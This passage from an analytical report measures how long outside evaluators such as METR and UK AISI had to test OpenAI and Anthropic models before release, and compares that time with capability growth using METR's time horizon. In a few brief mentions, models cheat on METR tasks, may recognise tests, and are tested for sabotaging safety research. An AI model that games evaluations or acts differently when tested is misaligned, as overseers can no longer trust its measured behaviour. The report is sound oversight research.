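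The survey covers only each company's longest window, so it is also unfair to companies that use few evaluators. If each evaluator independently had a 20% chance of getting more than three weeks, a company with one evaluator would have a 20% chance of reporting such a window. A company with ten would have an 89% chance, even though its typical evaluator had no more time.

For GPT-5.5, we can at least put limits on the average time outside evaluators had. OpenAI's system card names five outside organisations that evaluated the model. If one of them had the longest window, of 15 to 21 days, SecureBio had only the eight days it spent testing, and the other three had at least one day each, the average was between about 5 and 18 days. This range is too wide to show whether OpenAI gave evaluators more time than it did for earlier models.

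Selective disclosure can also create a false trend. If developers mostly publish long testing windows one year and frustrated evaluators mostly publish short ones the next, the published average will fall even if nobody's access has changed. A good reporting rule would therefore cover every evaluator, including those who asked for access and didn't get it.

### A reporting template

The template below draws on *STREAM (ChemBio)* and *Evaluation Cards*, which includes a timeline from running a test to releasing the results. The right-hand column fills in the template for GPT-5, which has unusually good public data. "No public figure" means that neither OpenAI nor the evaluators gave a figure in the accounts named so far.

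| What to report | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Date of first tested checkpoint | No public figure for internal tests; METR received its first on 10 July 2025 |
| Start of broad internal use | Before outside tests finished; no public date |
| Public release | 7 August 2025 |
| Versions tested | Inside: final checkpoint for all evaluations in the system card. Outside: early checkpoints and final candidates |
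| Changes after the final round of tests | None, according to OpenAI |
| Each outside evaluator's access dates, including refusals | METR's start date only; longest continuous access for any evaluator was more than two weeks |
| Limits on outside use | Higher than for ordinary customers, but capped; no public figure |
| Staff hours inside the company | No public figure |
| Outside hours | More than 9,000 for red teaming; no public figure for other work |
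| Expert reviewers, by field | No public figure |
| Time from results to release | Six days after METR's preliminary results; no public figure for internal tests |
| Time spent on fixes | No public figure |
| Tests planned but not finished | No public figure |

Readers can learn a lot from a single date. The six days, calculated from METR's dates and the launch date, show that OpenAI had less than a week to act on METR's preliminary findings, although it may have heard about problems earlier.

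A developer could complete most of the table without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Some entries are commercially sensitive because they might show rivals how fast a company trains its models or how many specialists it employs. Giving ranges, such as 5,000 to 10,000 staff hours, would avoid much of this problem, and a company could publish the exact dates a few months after release.

Publishing hours could also tempt companies to inflate them, for example by counting every meeting about the launch as testing. Reporting separate hours for running tests, reviewing results and fixing problems would help, although a company could still pad each category. The row for unfinished tests would be the hardest to verify, because outsiders usually don't know what a company had planned. Outside evaluators could fill it in for their own work if their contracts let them publish it without the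 developer's approval.

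## Comparing testing effort with model capability

Outsiders cannot add up a developer's total testing effort, so they cannot say whether it has kept pace with the models' capabilities. They can make a smaller comparison where one evaluator tested several models from the same developer and the dates are public. METR's work on OpenAI's models and UK AISI's work on Claude both meet these conditions. The comparison also needs a single measure of capability, and METR's time horizon is the best candidate for models released up to early 2026.

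### The capability series and where it stops

METR replaced its older set of tasks with the current one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. According to METR, the change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by more than half. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 1.5-fold on the old set and 1.8-fold on the new one, but comparing o3's value from the old set with GPT-5's from the new one would give 2.3-fold growth. The table therefore uses only the new set.

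| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 318 to 3,960 |

The first five values date from January. The value for Opus 4.6, just under 12 hours, comes from an analysis METR (2026) published in March after fixing a modelling mistake. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes. The very wide interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

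To estimate a horizon, METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. To estimate h well, it needs tasks the model often fails as well as tasks it usually completes.

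METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. None takes longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and it estimated the times for the rest. With so little data on long tasks, results on easy ones can shift the whole curve. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

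Since the day it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol can't extend the series either, because its estimate ran from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored its cheating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Results on those tasks would need a separate series, for the same reason that the two older sets can't be combined.

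Some of these errors matter less in a comparison, because the comparison uses the ratio of two horizons. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the ratios are still right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

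But equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the human time. The two main comparisons below start from horizons of more than an hour, so they avoid most of this problem.

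### METR's time with OpenAI's models

METR's testing time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One way to set this against capability is to calculate an elasticity, which economists use to compare two proportional changes:

elasticity = ln(T2/T1) / ln(C2/C1)

T1 and T2 are the testing times for the earlier and later model, C1 and C2 are their capabilities, and ln is the natural logarithm. If capability rises, an elasticity above one means that testing time grew faster than capability, and an elasticity of one means that it grew in the same proportion. At 0.5, a doubling of capability goes with about 41% more testing time. At zero, testing time stayed the same, and below zero it fell.

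OpenAI counted 15 days of work by METR on o3, and METR counted three weeks, or 21 days, on GPT-5. The horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 214 for GPT-5. The elasticity is ln(21/15) / ln(214/121) = 0.336 / 0.570 = 0.59. On these figures, METR's time grew by a smaller proportion than the horizon.

Other reasonable choices change the answer a lot.

| How to count METR's time | o3 | GPT-5 | Elasticity |
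|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count for o3, METR's for GPT-5 | 15 days | 21 days | 0.59 |
| METR's count for both | 21 days | 21 days | 0 |
| Working days to GPT-5's preliminary results, if o3's 15 were calendar days | 11 | 17 | 0.76 |
| Working days to GPT-5's preliminary results, if o3's 15 were working days | 15 | 17 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5's whole period from first checkpoint to release | 15 days | 28 days | 1.09 |
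| First row again, with horizons from the old task set | 15 days | 21 days | 0.88 |

None of these choices gives a negative elasticity. METR's time with OpenAI's models held steady or increased between April and August 2025, while the horizon nearly doubled. Using METR's own count for both models is probably the most consistent choice, and it gives an elasticity of zero. The estimate of 1.09 is the least trustworthy because it compares active testing on o3 with an access window for GPT-5.

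At the next step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, testing time instead fell from three weeks to two, while the time horizon rose from 138 to 173 minutes. This gives an elasticity of −1.8. Both horizons are old-set values, because METR's January table has no new-set value for Codex-Max. The elasticity makes a modest cut in testing look dramatic because the horizon grew by only a quarter, so the formula divides by a small number. The measure is most useful for pairs of models whose horizons differ a lot.

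An elasticity below one is not in itself a sign of neglect, because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't obviously need twice as long a test. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the testing window had grown in proportion from the 15 days for o3, it would have reached 240 days by September 2026. That is far longer than the gap between releases, and nobody has proposed it.

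### The British institute's time with Claude

UK AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six working days (eight calendar days) with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 320 to 719 minutes while the number of working days halved, so the elasticity of testing time with respect to horizon was ln(3/6) / ln(719/320), or −0.86.

| Choice | Testing time | Horizon (minutes) | Elasticity |
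|---|---|---|---|
| Working days | 6 to 3 | 320 to 719 | −0.86 |
| Eight calendar days against three days | 8 to 3 | 320 to 719 | −1.21 |
| Calendar days, if the three working days spanned a weekend | 8 to 5 | 320 to 719 | −0.58 |
| Working days, with Opus 4.5 lowered by 20% | 6 to 3 | 256 to 719 | −0.67 |
| Working days, private tasks only | 6 to 3 | About 320 to 431 | −2.33 |
| CAISI's window instead of UK AISI's | One week to one week | 320 to 719 | 0 |

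The private-task row leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has published, because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not. Without them, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' estimates hardly change. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at improving a program against a measurable score, which several of those tasks require.

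For UK AISI, the elasticity is negative on every count of days in the table, but its exact value is unreliable. The low end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 318 minutes, is less than 1% below the estimate for Opus 4.5. Using that value gives an elasticity of about +110, because testing time and capability would both have fallen. Using the high end gives −0.28. It is safer to conclude only that UK AISI's testing time halved while the time horizon probably grew substantially.

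CAISI's result is also a reason not to treat UK AISI's window as Anthropic's policy, since Anthropic gave CAISI a week for both models. The decline did not start earlier, because the elasticity from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 was small and positive, at about 0.2, counting weekdays and using the old task set for both.

The horizon is also an awkward yardstick for UK AISI's work on these models, because it measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, while the institute was testing whether the models would sabotage safety research. A more capable model probably needs more such testing, since it has more ways to cause trouble and may be better at recognising tests. But there is no reason to expect the amount of testing needed to grow in proportion to the horizon.

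METR appears to have had more time for its more recent work for Anthropic. Anthropic says METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, and METR (2026) reports the same length of access to Claude Opus 5.5. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in a single week. If that week had five working days, the later access periods were twice as long.

Neither new model has a usable horizon, but an upper limit on the elasticity can still be calculated. If Mythos 5.1 was at least as capable as Opus 4.6, which seems very likely, the horizon grew at least 12-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, and the elasticity is at most ln(2) / ln(12), or 0.28. METR's time therefore grew much more slowly than capability. This comparison is rougher than the others because the earlier figure for METR's time describes work done and the later one describes access.

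### More releases, less time for each

Time per model is only one measure of testing effort, because a developer that releases models more often also has more occasions to test. The table lists the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases since August 2025. "By" before a date means that the model was already public when METR published a result for it on that date.

| OpenAI model | Date | Anthropic model | Date |
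|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | By 6 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | By 19 November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | By 4 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | By 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | By 10 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited) | 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 |
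| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | By 22 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 |

The dates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are those of their system cards (for the latter, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the paired Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during this period. Counting those, it released a major model about every six weeks, compared with about every eight for OpenAI. OpenAI released four models in the five months between Codex-Max and GPT-5.5, and its releases since then have come eight to 11 weeks apart.

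When a company releases models more often, total testing time per year can rise even if each model is tested for less time. If a company releases a model every 26 weeks and gives an evaluator 20 days with each, the evaluator gets 40 days a year. If the company then switches to a release every eight weeks and cuts the window to 10 days, the evaluator gets 65 days a year, over 60% more.

UK AISI had about 14 weekdays in total to test three Claude models between 22 September 2025 and 5 February 2026. At that rate, it would have had about 38 weekdays in a year. If Anthropic had released only two models a year, that would have allowed 19 weekdays for each, close to the 20 days that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

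A yearly total is a good substitute only to the extent that work on one model carries over to the next. What the institute learned about Opus 4.5 in November is still useful in February if Opus 4.6 behaves similarly, but much less so if it doesn't. Three short windows also leave less room for slow work than one long one. An evaluator might develop a difficult new experiment in 19 days, but can't in three. Apollo ran into this lack of time with Opus 4.6.

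The yearly total should also be compared with how fast the models improve. Suppose Anthropic released a major model every six weeks and METR had 10 business days to test each one. With the horizon doubling every 131 days, METR would have about 31 business days of testing per doubling. But in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. If the horizon now doubles in half the time, METR would have only about 16 business days per doubling.

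### Commercial pressure, reuse or smaller steps

The usual explanation for short testing windows is competition between companies. The Financial Times' sources gave this explanation for o3 in 2025, and Axios gave it in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process for judging the risks was breaking down.

Commercial pressure is surely part of the explanation, but it is a poor predictor of which testing windows are short. If companies cut testing to keep up with a rival, windows should be shortest when two releases fall close together. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 fit this pattern, since GPT-5.3-Codex was public within about two weeks of that launch. But Mythos 5.1 came out two days before the date on GPT-6 Astra's system card, and METR still had its 10 business days. Competition was also intense in the year when METR's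 time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks. OpenAI may have lengthened the window for GPT-5 partly because of the criticism over o3, in which case public pressure counteracted commercial pressure.

A more innocent explanation is the reuse of earlier tests, which probably helped UK AISI get results from Opus 4.6 in three days. But reuse saves only some of the time an evaluation takes. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs behind a horizon estimate should in theory take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, even though the tasks already exist. Staff have to connect the new model, learn how it behaves, restart failed runs and check suspicious successes by hand.

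METR's two evaluations of Claude in September suggest that evaluators may spend the time saved by reusing tasks on more tests. METR used at least two of the same tasks for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. One was a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and in the other, the model judged conceptual arguments. METR had 10 business days with each model, and used three tasks for the first and five for the second. If reuse were the main reason for short testing windows, one would expect the second window to be shorter, though this is only one pair of evaluations.

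Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic did not run its earlier automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. Dropping a test that every new model passes is reasonable, and it reduces testing effort even when the developer is not rushing. The reduction is temporary if the developer has to build a harder replacement. Anthropic now relies more on its staff's experience of working with the model, which is informative but hard to measure as testing time.

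The third explanation is that each release is a smaller step and needs less testing. If horizons double every 131 days, a model released eight weeks after its predecessor would on average have a horizon only about 35% longer. Codex-Max fits this explanation well. METR's testing window shrank, and the model's horizon on the old task set was only 25% longer than GPT-5's, compared with the increase of about 55% that the set's trend would have predicted over the same interval.

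Opus 4.6 does not fit well with the idea that testing time follows the size of the capability gain. Over the 73 days after Opus 4.5, the trend would have predicted a time horizon about 1.5 times as long, but the main estimate is 2.2 times as long, so UK AISI's testing window should have grown. The gain looks ordinary only on private tasks, where the horizon is about 1.35 times as long. The parties who agreed on the three-day window could not have used METR's first horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR published two weeks after the launch. They may have wrongly expected a small update.

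Anthropic's later models seem to have improved in smaller steps. The company combines many benchmarks into an index on which Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 162.0. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty, as each confidence interval is about 10 points wide. The index can't replace the horizon in the elasticity formula because its zero point is arbitrary. Anthropic set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130, and choosing 30 instead would have changed every ratio between scores.

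A model that improves only slightly overall can still improve a lot in a particular skill. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at the model-training competition, but remained below expert level at open-ended research and judging arguments. Progress also looks smaller on some kinds of work than on others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models lead Epoch AI's general capability index, but that neither met the organisation's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

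UK AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 before release doesn't belong in this comparison, because the American government's request may explain it.

Records of what evaluators asked for would best distinguish between the explanations. If UK AISI asked for four weeks with Opus 4.6 and Anthropic offered three days because of a launch date, that would be strong evidence of commercial pressure. If the institute said that three days was enough, it would be more likely that it reused earlier tests or expected only a small step in capability. To tell those two apart, one would need to know which tests the evaluator reused, which it wrote for the new model, and what both sides expected the model to be able to do.

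METR's access dates for Claude Mythos Preview would be especially useful, but Anthropic has not published them. That model was an unusually large jump in capability, so the parties could hardly have expected a minor update. If METR had several weeks with it and much less time with the models before and after it, the size of the jump would seem to affect testing time. A short window would count against the third explanation and leave reuse or pressure as the remaining ones.

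A launch delayed for reasons unrelated to testing, such as a shortage of chips, would also show whether evaluators had enough time. Suppose the delay is two weeks and the developer lets them keep their access. If they use the extra time to run tests they had dropped, they were short of time before. If they still finish on the original date, the window was probably long enough for the tests they had planned.

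### How person-hours and automation could reverse the answer

All of these elasticities are based on calendar time, and their sign can change if testing is measured in hours of work instead. Outside experts tested GPT-4 over several months. If GPT-5's outside testers had only a few weeks, as METR and Microsoft's team did, calendar time fell while capability rose, so the elasticity is negative.

Outside red teaming, however, rose from an estimated 500–2,000 hours for GPT-4 to more than 9,000 for GPT-5. The time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the two models, so the elasticity of red-teaming hours with respect to time horizon is between about 0.37 and 0.70. Testing therefore appears to have either fallen or risen as capability rose, depending on the unit used to measure it.

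Fithian's finding would raise the second figure. About half of the horizon's growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5, measured on a log scale, took place below 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Excluding that half gives an elasticity of roughly 0.8 to 1.5, so outside red teaming may have kept up with capability or even grown faster. The calculation is rough because the GPT-4 total is an estimate and neither total includes OpenAI's own staff.

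The same could be true of METR's windows. METR has not published how many people worked on o3 or Codex-Max, so its labour could have risen between the two even though the window did not. It also had more evidence on Mythos 5.1 than its 10 days of access suggest, because Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR called these its main evidence and used its own tests to complement them. An evaluator that uses a developer's results learns more per day but depends on that developer's measurements.

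Including machine time would change the result even more, but OpenAI has published no earlier figure to compare with the 700,000 GPU hours it used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. GPU hours also rise when a model needs more computation for each answer, so the formula could give a positive elasticity even if testing had become no more thorough. The number of distinct attacks would be a better measure of effort if companies agreed on how to count them.

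Automation can also let staff cover more test runs per hour, so testing might increase even if staff hours stay flat. METR, for example, uses language models and keyword searches to pick out runs in which a model may have cheated, and its staff then review those runs. Designing the tests has been harder to automate. For its November update, METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.
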